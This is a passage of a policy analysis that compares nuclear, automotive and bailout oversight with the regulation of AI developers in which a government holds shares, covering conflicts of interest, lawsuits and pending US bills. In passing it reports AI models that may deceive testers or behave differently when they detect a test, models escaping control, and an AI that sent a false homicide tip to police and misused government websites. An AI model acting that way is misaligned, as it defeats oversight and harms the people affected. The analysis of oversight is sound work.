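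In 2022 the government publicly pressed EDF, mostly about supply and prices. In September the energy minister announced that EDF had committed to restarting every reactor by the winter. To protect consumers, the government also made EDF sell more of its power to competitors at low prices. EDF asked for about €8.3 billion in compensation, but France's highest administrative court rejected the claim. ASN relaxed one set of rules in the summer of 2022, temporarily letting five plants discharge warmer water into rivers. It published those decisions, which concerned river life rather than reactor safety.

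ASN, the French nuclear regulator, had warned for years that France needed spare generating capacity, because its reactors share a few designs and one defect could affect many of them at once. A regulator with the legal power to close a plant may hesitate to use it if hospitals would lose electricity. When many reactors were shut down in 2022, France could import power and burn gas, though at great expense. If a government ran its tax offices, hospitals and army on a single AI model that turned out to be dangerous, its regulator might similarly hesitate to shut the model down.

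In January 2025 France merged ASN with the institute that supplied its technical advice, forming the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection (ASNR). Supporters expected faster decisions on the new reactors the government wants. Many of the institute's staff opposed the merger, because a separate institute could publish advice that the regulator then had to answer. The public may now find it harder to learn when the authority's experts disagree with its commissioners.

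### The Tennessee Valley Authority: one government on both sides

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is the clearest American case of a federal safety regulator overseeing a federally owned company. It owns seven reactors at three plants. According to ExchangeMonitor's *TVA Watts Bar Plant Slapped With Near $1M Fine*, the two reactors at Watts Bar in Tennessee also produce, or were due to produce, tritium for nuclear weapons. The US government therefore owns and regulates Watts Bar and is also its military customer.

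The NRC has not exempted TVA from its oversight. In 1985 TVA shut all five reactors it then operated because of safety problems. As in France in 2022, the company shut the reactors itself but needed the regulator's agreement to restart them. The first restarted in 1988 and the last in 2007.

More recent penalties concerned honesty and the treatment of staff as well as engineering.

| Date | Penalty announced | What the NRC found |
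|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | $145,000 | TVA gave incomplete and inaccurate information that mattered to a licensing decision |
| August 2020 | $606,942 | Two employees suffered adverse treatment after raising concerns about a workplace where people feared to report problems |
| November 2020 | $903,471, later revised to $303,471 | Operators at Watts Bar broke procedures during a 2015 start-up and did not document it properly |

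TVA admitted the violation over licensing information, according to the NRC (2019). In the case of the two employees, the NRC (2020) also issued an order barring a senior TVA executive from NRC-licensed work for five years.

TVA takes in roughly $10 billion a year, so even the largest of these penalties came to less than an hour of revenue. The money stays within the federal government, while TVA's electricity customers bear the cost. If the penalties changed anything, it was probably because the NRC published them and named managers.

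The penalty for the 2015 incident came almost five years later, and the NRC's *Revised Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty $303,471* (2021) then cut it by two-thirds. The cut alone does not show favouritism, since private operators also contest penalties.

In 2025 President Trump intervened in both the TVA and the NRC. By 1 April he had dismissed two TVA directors, including the chairman, leaving the board short of the five members it needed for major decisions. Tennessee's two senators had just called for new leadership that would build reactors faster. On 23 May Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider how it estimates the harm from low doses of radiation. In June he dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause. A year later the Supreme Court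 endorsed the president's power to do this at such agencies, according to *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026).

The order also directed the NRC to cut the work of the expert safety committee to the minimum the law requires. The AEC had overridden this committee's doubts in 1956. Congress gave the committee a legal basis in 1957, so an executive order could reduce its work but not abolish it.

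On 29 September 2026 the NRC issued the country's first construction permit for a small modular reactor, at TVA's Clinch River site (Rowe 2026, *US approves first small modular nuclear reactor construction permit*). TVA had applied in May 2025, so the review took about 16 months. That is quick, but it does not prove that the review was careless, especially since the NRC had already approved the site in 2019.

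The president was still filling TVA's board on 3 December 2026, when the White House's *Nominations Sent to the Senate* (2026) listed a new nominee, Nelwyn Inman.

The legal separation of 1974 still exists, but the president now appoints and can dismiss the heads of both TVA and its regulator. Nothing suggests that Trump dismissed Hanson to protect the government's investment in TVA. The order also applies to private reactors, and its stated aim is to expand nuclear power.

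### Comparing the regulators

| Regulator | Independence | Technical staff | Power to stop a reactor | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEC, to 1975 | None from promotion | Capable but overloaded | Yes | Withheld an expert report and test results |
| NISA, to 2012 | Part of the promoting ministry | Weak, according to the inquiry | Yes, through the minister | Poor, according to the inquiry |
| NRA | Five-year terms; parliament must consent to appointments | Own staff, including a technical agency absorbed in 2014 | Used at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa from 2021 to 2023 | Broadcasts its meetings online |
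| ASN, now ASNR | Six-year terms without renewal | Own experts since the 2025 merger | Used in 2016 and 2017 | Publishes its inspection letters |
| NRC | Five-year terms, but the president dismissed a member in 2025 | Large staff, with inspectors living near each plant | Controlled the restart of TVA's reactors after 1985 | Publishes violations and penalties |

Every government in the table had the legal power to stop a reactor, including the two whose regulators did worst. A law that lets an AI regulator block a release is therefore necessary, but it is little indication of whether the regulator will ever use that power.

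Technical skill was not enough either. The AEC had excellent scientists, and its expert committee raised the main doubts about the Detroit reactor in time. The commissioners overruled the committee because they also wanted the reactor built. Among its other weaknesses, NISA often lacked the knowledge to challenge TEPCO. A regulator seems to need both its own experts and leaders who gain nothing from approval.

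State ownership matters less in these cases than one might expect. The worst failure among them occurred under a private operator, and two state-controlled companies later faced fairly strict regulators. But these cases do not show that state ownership is harmless, because France and Japan are rich democracies with long nuclear experience, and governments without those advantages may behave differently. The Soviet Union both owned and supervised its reactors, and it had the worst accident of all, at Chernobyl in 1986, although secrecy and reactor design also contributed.

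### Where AI differs

A nuclear inspector can compare a measurement with a limit. In 1934 a committee of American radiation experts recommended a maximum daily dose for workers, and by the late 1950s the usual limits were 5 rem a year for workers and 0.5 rem for members of the public. Scientists disputed these limits, and professional bodies lowered them several times. But the bodies that proposed them were outside the Atomic Energy Commission, and anyone with the right instruments could check whether a plant complied. In 1968 most American plants released less than 3 percent of the radioactivity allowed in their liquid waste.

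AI has no comparable number. There is no agreed limit on how often a model may deceive its testers before it is too dangerous to release, and no agreed way to turn such a test result into a probability of harm. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, the model had failed to meet a standard that OpenAI set itself. A regulator without an agreed limit has to rely on judgement, which is harder to defend in court and easier for an owner or promoter to influence.

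Standards for testing are also weaker for AI than for nuclear power. Nuclear engineers can check a pipe for cracks with ultrasound, but an AI model may act differently when it detects a test, so the results may not show how it will behave in use. The Idaho experiments are the closer parallel, because researchers had to guess from a small-scale model of a reactor how a full-sized one would behave. AI developers face the same problem with each larger system they train.

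Reactors run for decades, so their regulators can take time over decisions. The AEC could spend a year and a half on hearings about emergency cooling, and the NRA could keep a plant shut for 32 months while TEPCO repaired its security. If an AI regulator took 18 months to judge a model, the model would probably have been replaced by then. An AI regulator would therefore need to examine how a developer trains, tests and secures its models in general, and be able to halt a particular model within days.

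A released AI model is hard to recall, so the regulator's decision before release matters more than its power to order a shutdown afterwards. But by the time of that decision, the developer has already paid to train the model. The Three Mile Island commission described the same problem with reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did its full safety review only when a plant was nearly ready to run, after the owner had spent or committed hundreds of millions of dollars, and that spending could make the regulator reluctant to demand major changes. A government that owned an AI developer would have paid for some of the training itself, so its regulator would do better to set the conditions before training begins.

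## Auditors, disclosure and courts

The nuclear regulators in France and Japan supervised the companies that ran the reactors but had no power over the ministries and funds that owned those companies. Someone else has to check how the state behaves as a shareholder. In the United States, auditors, Congress and the courts had to do this after the 2008 financial crisis, and they have had to do it again since 2025 with much less preparation.

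### The watchdogs of 2008

In October 2008 Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), a $700 billion fund that rescued banks and later car makers. The same law created a special inspector general, who audited the programme, investigated fraud and reported to Congress every quarter. It also created a five-member Congressional Oversight Panel, chosen by the leaders of both parties, which published a report every month. The law required the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to report at least every 60 days, and the Treasury to publish the price of each purchase within two business days.

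The watchdogs overseeing the US bailout were willing to criticise the Treasury. In September 2009 the Congressional Oversight Panel, chaired by the law professor Elizabeth Warren, suggested moving the government's shares in General Motors and Chrysler into an independent trust to limit conflicts of interest, but the Treasury kept the shares.

In 2009 GM agreed to top up the pensions of unionised workers at Delphi, its former parts division, but not those of Delphi's salaried staff. The special inspector general investigated whether the Treasury had influenced this decision. Three former Treasury officials refused to be interviewed until a House committee called them to a hearing in 2012, and the inspector general had no power to compel them. The report found that the Treasury had played a part. It came out in August 2013, four years after GM's decision and a few months before the government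 sold its last GM shares.

The Treasury also set rules for itself. It would vote only on major matters such as board elections and mergers, put no government employees on boards, stay out of daily business and sell as soon as practicable. These rules were policy, not law, and they did not cover members of Congress. In *When the Government is the Controlling Shareholder*, Kahan and Rock (2010) describe how Barney Frank, a congressman from Massachusetts, called GM's chief executive about a distribution centre that GM planned to close in Frank's state, and the centre stayed open. Kahan and Rock argue that a friendly suggestion from an official carries far more weight when the government owns 30 to 80 percent of the company.

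### General Motors and the ignition switch

The Treasury put about $49.5 billion into GM and owned 61 percent of the company's shares after its 2009 bankruptcy. It had already forced out the chief executive, Rick Wagoner, as a condition of further loans. The Treasury sold almost half of its shares when GM returned to the stock market in November 2010 and the last of them in December 2013. In total, it recovered about $10.5 billion less than it had invested.

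Two months later GM began recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch. The switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. The recall grew to about 2.6 million cars, and GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. GM engineers had known since the early 2000s that the switch was weaker than specified. In 2006 they changed it without changing the part number, which confused later investigators.

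The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, had missed the defect too. In 2007 one of its division heads proposed investigating why airbags were failing in the Chevrolet Cobalt, but a panel of colleagues decided against it. The agency looked at the problem again in 2010 and again took no action.

Two official inquiries examined this failure. Staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee reported in September 2014 that NHTSA had enough information to find the defect in 2007, including a state trooper's report that linked the switch to the airbags. The agency's investigators had not understood how the airbags worked when the power was off. In June 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency had poor data, weak statistical methods and badly trained staff. One employee did the first screening of consumer complaints,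 often hundreds in a day.

Neither inquiry found that the Treasury's shares had influenced the decisions not to investigate. The first decision came in November 2007, more than a year before the government put any money into GM, so ownership cannot explain it. The second came while the Treasury was GM's largest shareholder, but the reasons the inquiries gave for the first failure, such as ignorance of the airbags, would also explain the second. However, the inquiries were mainly about data, training and procedures, and might have missed any informal pressure from another department.

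GM, not the Treasury, was hiding the defect, even though the recall started soon after the government sold its stake. An inquiry that GM commissioned from the former prosecutor Anton Valukas found that the company's board did not hear of the defect until February 2014. The Treasury had chosen most of that board's original members. As at Volkswagen, having votes and appointing board members did not let the state find out what the engineers knew.

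The evidence that the government favoured GM is better on tax. American law limits how far a company can use old losses to reduce its tax bill after a large change of ownership. The Treasury issued notices saying that this limit did not apply to companies it had rescued, even when it later sold its shares. Mark Ramseyer, a law professor, and Eric Rasmusen, an economist, calculated that GM had about $45 billion of such losses. At the 35 percent tax rate of the time, those losses could save GM almost $16 billion. Ramseyer and Rasmusen argued that the notices had no legal basis. The Treasury could reply that the limit exists to stop companies from trading in tax losses, which was not the purpose of the rescue. Either way, the department that owned the shares had made them more valuable by rewriting a rule. Rival car makers could do little about it, because American courts rarely let one company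 challenge another's tax break.

### Toyota and the government's rival car maker

In late 2009 and early 2010 Toyota recalled millions of cars because the accelerator could stick or get trapped by a floor mat. On 3 February 2010 the transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, told a congressional hearing that owners of the recalled cars should stop driving them, but he soon said he had misspoken. NHTSA fined Toyota $16.4 million that April, the most the law then allowed for one violation, and imposed two more fines in December.

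The governors of Alabama, Indiana, Kentucky and Mississippi complained to Congress that the government had a conflict of interest because it owned a large part of Toyota's competitors. All four states had Toyota plants or were getting one. The conflict was real, since GM was offering Toyota owners up to $1,000 to switch.

The rest of the evidence points mostly the other way:

- NHTSA had been lenient with Toyota for years before the rescue, opening several investigations into sudden acceleration and closing them without finding the cause.
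- It asked NASA engineers to look for an electronic fault, which would have been much worse for Toyota than floor mats. They found none, and LaHood announced the result himself in February 2011.
- In March 2014 Toyota admitted misleading the public about the defects and agreed to pay $1.2 billion. By then the government had no GM shares to protect.
- NHTSA opened an investigation into the Chevrolet Cobalt's power steering in January 2010, at the height of the Toyota affair. GM recalled 1.3 million cars within weeks.

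The last of these is also a little awkward for the agency, because the Cobalt was one of the cars with the bad ignition switch.

The Chevrolet Volt, GM's plug-in hybrid, was a more difficult case. A Volt caught fire about three weeks after a government crash test in May 2011, and NHTSA did not tell the public until November. House Republicans accused the agency of protecting a car that the administration had promoted. NHTSA replied that it had needed the time to find out what caused the fire, and in January 2012 it concluded that the Volt was no more likely to burn than other cars. GM strengthened the battery's protection anyway. NHTSA's explanation for the delay is believable, but the public had less reason to trust it because the government owned a third of GM.

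The claim that the government treated Toyota harshly is therefore unproven, and probably wrong as a general account. A proper test would compare how readily NHTSA investigated GM with how readily it investigated Ford, which took no rescue money, for similar numbers of complaints before, during and after the government's ownership of GM shares.

### The stakes taken since 2025

In 2008 Congress created a special inspector general and an oversight panel for the financial bailout, but it has created neither for the stakes that the US government has bought since 2025. GAO and each department's inspector general can audit those stakes, but nobody is responsible for overseeing the portfolio as a whole. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the inspectors general of the Defense and Energy departments, both of which have since taken stakes.

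The government publishes no register of its holdings, so the public has to rely on private lists such as the Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard*. The dashboard leaves out ordinary investments by the Development Finance Corporation but counts unexercised warrants and pending deals.

An official register would settle how many stakes the government holds and help outsiders find links between those companies and AI developers. In October 2026 the Commerce Department signed a letter of intent that could give it a stake in Helion, a fusion power company, according to *Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies* (Ehsan, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman is a major investor in Helion. Such links can matter to an AI regulator, but outsiders currently have to find them one press release at a time. Intel disclosed the terms of the government's stake in a public filing, but Roytburg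 points out that private companies like the laser developer xLight have no such filings.

Officials also disclose little about their own financial interests. Accounts in President Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, according to Roytburg. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says a trust managed by his children holds the assets.

#### Budget rules

Federal budget rules usually record the purchase of shares as spending and provide few ways to record their later value. Roytburg notes that no budget document shows the Intel stake's rise in value. For TARP, Congress required a different method, which estimated the final cost of each investment after allowing for repayments and market risk, and updated the estimate as conditions changed. Without something similar, members of Congress cannot look up how much the government could lose if a regulator is strict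 with a company the government partly owns.

#### Legal authority

The TARP law expressly let the Treasury buy financial assets. Of the four agencies that hold the recent stakes, only the Development Finance Corporation has clear legal authority to own shares, according to Roytburg, and Congress designed that authority for projects in developing countries. The Commerce Department relies on the CHIPS Act. Todd Young, the Republican senator who drafted the basis of that law, said it was never meant to let the government take a large stake in Intel or any other company, according to *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies* (Nazzaro, 2026).

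The U.S. Supreme Court's *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995) recounts how federal agencies freely set up companies during the Depression and the Second World War, sometimes without a clear legal basis. By 1945 the government had 58 corporations with assets of $29.6 billion. Congress then passed the Government Corporation Control Act, which required audits of listed corporations, including partly owned ones, and banned new government corporations unless Congress specifically approved them. The law is still in force, but it does not obviously cover a minority stake in an existing private company such as Intel, which is not on the law's list and does not act as a government agency.

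#### Bills, hearings and a lawsuit

In June 2026 senators proposed limits on the Pentagon's investments (Williams, 2026, *Pentagon's growing role as an investor draws new scrutiny on Capitol Hill*). In November a group of organisations wrote to the Armed Services committees to oppose writing government equity stakes into law at all (R Street Institute, *Coalition Warns Against Plan to Codify Government Ownership of Equity Stakes*). Their objection shows a difficulty with regulating the stakes by law, since such a law also makes them legal.

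The party that controls a chamber of Congress can call hearings and subpoena witnesses. Fortune's *Trump backlash adds new risks to the stocks the government owns* (2026) reports that Warren, now a senator, has written to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to question the Intel deal. Hearings could reveal a lot, but whether they are held depends on who won the last election, whereas the 2008 watchdogs had a duty to report regardless of which party was in power.

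The most serious challenge so far is a lawsuit by Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, who wants a court to undo the government's stake. Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026) lists Intel, its directors, Lutnick and the Commerce Department as defendants. Paisner alleges that the board "caved to the government's extortion", according to *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026). Board minutes record that directors found the proposed terms unattractive as they stood, and they approved the deal two days later. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. The official who delivered the government's warnings, David Shapiro, is apparently the same Commerce Department lawyer whom Trump put on the board of US Steel. Both Intel and the government have asked the judge to dismiss the case, which he is due to hear on 10 December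 2026.

### Suing the government as a shareholder

If a private investor controls a company and makes it do something that benefits the investor at the other shareholders' expense, those shareholders can sue. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, the investor may have to prove that both the price of the deal and the process that led to it were fair, and a court can block the deal or award damages.

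Kahan and Rock imagine that the Treasury controls both a car maker and a finance company, and presses the finance company to lend cheaply to the car maker and its customers. In an AI version, the government would press a chipmaker to sell cheaply to a developer in which the government owned a larger share than it did in the chipmaker. The chipmaker's other investors would lose money so that the government could gain.

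Those investors would face **sovereign immunity**, the rule that nobody can sue the federal government without its consent. Congress has consented to some kinds of lawsuit in three main laws, but none fits this case well.

| Law | What it allows | Difficulty for a shareholder |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Tort Claims Act | Damages for wrongs such as negligence | Disloyalty to other shareholders may not count as this kind of wrong, and the law exempts decisions that involve official discretion |
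| Tucker Act | Money claims based on a contract, a law or the Constitution | The shareholder must find a separate right to the money, because the act creates none |
| Administrative Procedure Act | Orders to stop or cancel unlawful agency action | No damages, and courts may not review what a law leaves to an agency's discretion |

The government can also move a case from a state court to a federal one. Paisner's lawsuit reached the federal court in Delaware this way in April 2026. It now falls under the Administrative Procedure Act, according to Justia.

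Paisner may have a better chance than the shareholders in the 2010 example. Kahan and Rock expected the government to argue that the TARP law gave the Treasury discretion over how to manage its shares. The Commerce Department has no equally clear law to cite, so the doubts about its authority could help a shareholder overcome immunity. But other obstacles remain. A claim that a deal harmed the company normally belongs to the company, and its board is often very reluctant to sue a government the company depends on. The AIG shareholders' case failed on similar grounds.

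A shareholder can sue the directors instead. The directors could answer that giving in to the government was good for the company because the government could have done it much more harm. Kahan and Rock thought Delaware law had not settled whether this counts as acting in good faith. They thought asking a court to block an unfair deal was more promising than seeking damages, because the court could block it even if every director had meant well. But they also advised Delaware's courts to avoid confronting the federal government.

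In a longer article with the same title, Kahan and Rock (2011) concluded that government control left Delaware's protections "largely displaced, but hardly replaced" by federal law. They saw little promise in rules set in advance or lawsuits afterwards, and thought the government should either develop new forms of accountability or sell its stake soon.

Immunity matters much less for a 5 percent stake in an AI developer. Under a 2025 Delaware law, a shareholder with less than a third of the votes normally does not control a company, so a government with 5 percent would owe the other shareholders no special duties.

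Immunity would matter a great deal with a 50 percent stake, and the Sanders bill would expand it. According to the text from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the bill's protection from lawsuits covers decisions of the whole board as well as the fund's own directors. This would rule out even the legal route that Kahan and Rock thought most promising. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* objects that the bill would also protect private directors who went along with the government's. Supporters could answer that directors cannot put public safety first if shareholders can sue them for it. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) says that companies or their shareholders might also challenge the transfer of shares as unconstitutional.

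These lawsuits protect investors. Someone injured by an AI model would sue the developer, which could not claim immunity merely because the government owned some shares. Even the Tennessee Valley Authority, which the government owns outright, can be sued over its commercial activities. In 2019 the Supreme Court let a man sue it after a power line struck him while he was fishing from a boat.

### When the Constitution applies to a company

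The US Constitution restricts the government but mostly does not restrict private companies. For example, the First Amendment stops a city from removing a poster because of its political message, but a private landlord may do so. This distinction leaves open whether the Constitution's restrictions apply to a company that the government partly owns.

In 1992 the artist Michael Lebron rented a huge billboard in New York's Pennsylvania Station for a political display. Amtrak, the national passenger railway, rejected it. Lebron sued, and Amtrak answered that the law that created it said it was not a government agency. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not settle the matter with a label. A company is part of the government for First Amendment purposes if:

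1. the government created it by special law;
2. it exists to further governmental objectives; and
3. the government keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

Amtrak met all three conditions. The president appointed six of its nine directors, and the transportation secretary chose two more by voting the government's shares.

The requirement that government control be "permanent" has mattered in court. In 2017 a federal appeals court held that the mortgage company Fannie Mae was not part of the government, although a federal agency had run it since 2008, because that control was supposed to be temporary. By the same reasoning, GM probably would not have counted as part of the government in 2009 either. A government can therefore control a company for years without the Constitution applying to the company, as long as the control is meant to be temporary.

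The table shows how the law applies to a passive 5 percent stake in a developer such as OpenAI and to the 50 percent stake proposed in the Sanders bill.

| | 5 percent, passive | 50 percent, Sanders bill |
|---|---|---|
| Created by special law | No | Generally no, though the bill would force some companies to split off their AI business |
| Furthers governmental objectives | No more than before | Probably, since the bill sets public goals for the fund's directors |
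| Permanent power to appoint a majority of directors | No | Uncertain, because half the votes do not guarantee a majority of seats |
| The company is part of the government | No | Probably not, but a court could disagree |
| The Freedom of Information Act covers the company | No | Possibly |

A government seat on an AI developer's board would not by itself make the First Amendment apply to the company. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not apply to a non-profit company that ran New York's public-access television channels, even though a local official chose two of its 13 directors.

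In the second column, a court could distinguish usually winning board elections from having the authority to appoint a majority of the board. The bill's 60 percent penalty rate for underpaying the tax would remove this doubt about the third condition, so a developer that underpaid could come closer to being part of the government than one that paid in full.

#### Speech

Users of a developer in which the government holds a 5 percent stake would have no First Amendment claim against the company for closing their accounts or refusing their requests, but they might have one against officials who pressed it to do so. In 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed that officials may not coerce a private company into punishing someone's speech. In another case that year, it dismissed a lawsuit over official pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs could not tie the harm they feared to what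 the officials had done. Users would find it equally hard to tie a closed account or a refused request to a phone call from a shareholding ministry.

If a court treated a half-owned developer as part of the government, the company could not close a user's account because of the user's political opinions. It is less clear that the Constitution would require the model's answers to be neutral. Governments are allowed to express their own views, and a court might treat the answers as government speech. The government could then instruct the chatbot to defend the president, though users could still criticise him without losing their accounts.

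Becoming part of the government could also affect a developer's safety work. Developers scan conversations for signs that someone is planning a cyberattack or building a weapon. The Fourth Amendment's limits on government searches generally do not apply when a private company does this on its own initiative. *Lebron* decided only the First Amendment question, but courts could extend its reasoning and require a warrant or special justification for the scanning. On the other hand, a developer that was part of the government would probably lose the right to challenge safety laws as violations of its own free speech. A developer with a 5 percent government stake would keep that right and could use it to resist a law requiring it to publish its test results.

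#### Records requests

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records, and its definition of an agency includes a "Government controlled corporation". Courts have usually looked for federal control rather than federal funding alone. A 5 percent stake would not be enough. A 50 percent stake might be, especially if the fund's directors ran the business. Congress could avoid years of argument by stating in law that the Act applies, as it did for Amtrak.

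It is easier to get records from the government agency that holds the shares than from the developer. Anyone could ask the Commerce Department for its emails about an AI developer, although it could withhold trade secrets, confidential business information and much of its internal advice. Such requests are less useful when the stake is passive, because a department without information rights has few of the company's documents to release.

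The Sanders bill would require the fund to publish all its votes at least every three months. It would also require an annual report on the positions taken by "each commissioner serving on the board of directors" of an AI company. But the bill bars commissioners from serving on those boards and provides for other representatives instead, so the report, read literally, would cover nobody.

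## Who would oversee a part-owned AI developer today

Audits, lawsuits and records requests mostly concern decisions a government has already made. If the US government took a stake in OpenAI, someone would still have to judge OpenAI's next model before its release. Several bodies in the United States and Europe could do part of that job. Whether they could resist pressure from a government that owns shares depends on who appoints and dismisses their heads, who funds them, who can give them orders, what they can stop, and whether their parent organisation also owns or promotes AI companies.

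### The Commerce Department

An **evaluation body** is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. The main federal one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Commerce also holds the government's Intel shares and leads most of the federal equity deals that Hillman counted.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick rebranded the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025, according to FedScoop. He could do this by announcement because no law establishes the centre, and a later secretary could shrink or close it in the same way. A draft bill of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have written CAISI into law and authorised $100 million a year for three years. It would have kept the centre inside Commerce, under a director appointed by the secretary, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section-by-Section*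 from Rep. Trahan's office.

When the Commerce Department announced the rebranding, it also gave CAISI the promotional job of guarding American technology against burdensome regulation by foreign governments. That job fits poorly with testing whether the technology is dangerous.

CAISI cannot stop a release, and developers give it access to their models voluntarily. Commerce can stop one with export controls, which it imposed on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, on 12 June 2026. Six days later, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick about the department's legal authority, technical evaluations and review process, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). A LawAI commentary leaves open whether the controls on Fable were wise, but argues that the government improvised,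 relied on legally doubtful powers not designed for such models, and gave the company no due process.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls after about two and a half weeks. If it had owned shares in OpenAI at the time, it would have been restricting Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, without a published standard that outsiders could use to check the decision. The decision might still have been honest, but Anthropic would have had no good way to tell.

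Nvidia could soon present the same problem. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Congress is looking into the diversion of Nvidia chips to China through a company called Megaspeed, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers he had been unaware of it. Commerce enforces the export rules on those chips. If the president went ahead with a stake in Nvidia and gave the shares to Commerce, as he did with Intel's, the department would lose money on any penalty that lowered the share price.

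A second federal overseer, the Super Intelligence Force, is part of the White House. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and improperly interacted with government websites. The White House responded that companies must report such incidents and repair the harm, and the Force called this "not optional". Only weeks earlier, the president had endorsed a voluntary system (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*). The Force has since given frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models, until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

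Congress has passed no frontier AI law for the Force to enforce. But a company that ignores the Force has to consider export controls and government contracts, so the voluntary system may already not be fully voluntary in practice. A body inside the White House has no independence from the president.

### The three bills

The main proposals in Congress would put these powers on a firmer legal footing, and all three would put the new regulator in Commerce.

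Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, first introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and is sponsoring a revised version. Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Hashim and colleagues compare the three proposals.

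| Proposal | Who would test the models | Main power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but would set no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No advanced model could go on release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release |

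The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. The act would cover models that a company uses only internally as well as released ones. The secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

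None of this establishes what a secretary should do about a model from a company in which the department owns shares. In the July text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), neither the definition that creates the regulator's post nor the section on its rule-making powers separates the post from the department's shareholdings. Hashim and colleagues mention no separation clause in any of the three proposals, and *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jacobs, mentions none for the SAFE AI Act. The omission is understandable, since no federal department owns part of a leading developer yet. But a European state that kept a stake in a telecoms company was legally required to separate its role as regulator from its role as owner.

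In that statement, Maloy says the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes". Evaluators from Commerce would be outsiders at a fully private developer, but if Commerce held shares in the developer, they would work for one of its owners.

The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would also see confidential information about unreleased models at every large developer, including the competitors of any company in which the department had a stake. They would know far more than Volkswagen's state directors did, but their access would create a conflict of interest. The New York Fed used a trust for its AIG shares partly to avoid this conflict.

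#### How the July FRONTIER text could favour an owner

Under the July text, the secretary of Commerce would appoint the regulator, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the president appoints all the other under secretaries of Commerce and the Senate confirms them. It attributes the difference to drafting, because an earlier version gave the same work to a CAISI director whom the secretary would choose. Whatever the reason, the secretary, who votes the Intel shares, would choose the AI regulator without a confirmation hearing at which senators could ask about the conflict of interest.

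The bill's safety test weighs a model's "anticipated benefits" against its catastrophic risk, but the definition does not specify whose benefits count. A department that promotes American AI would probably estimate the benefits generously even without owning shares, and a financial interest would give it another reason to do so. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, by helping to make weapons, acting without human oversight or escaping control. The bill excludes lost equity value from property damage, so a fall in the share price could not count as a catastrophe.

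The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". If the armed forces used a model for a lawful cyberattack, the risk from that attack would apparently not count. The government's use of a model as a customer would therefore get less scrutiny than a private customer's use.

The under secretary could also raise, but not lower, the thresholds for coverage under the law. Verification organisations would assess only "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Any higher thresholds would still have to cover the companies that pose catastrophic risk and could not take effect for 180 days, so raising them would be a clumsy way to help one company.

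The bill is much stricter about private conflicts of interest. A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. A verification organisation must show that it is independent of the AI industry and report where its money comes from. But it needs a licence from the under secretary, who can revoke the licence for several reasons, including a finding that technology has made the organisation's methods obsolete. A verifier that had just failed a model from a developer the government part-owns would have reason to worry about its next licence review. Expert panels would advise on licences, which may help, although the under secretary would set the procedures for forming the panels.

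The regulator could sit outside Commerce. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal by Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, for compulsory testing in the Department of Energy. That department holds far fewer equity deals than Commerce, but it inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's role of promoting nuclear energy, so it has its own history of wanting a technology to succeed.

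VandeHei and Allen report that OpenAI's idea of giving the government a 5 percent stake would probably need congressional approval. If so, Congress could make a separate regulator a condition of that approval.

### Can Congress still protect a regulator from the president?

Moving the regulator to another department would put it under a different secretary but the same president. For most of the past century, Congress could go further by creating a commission whose members the president could not dismiss at will. The Supreme Court has now largely removed that option.

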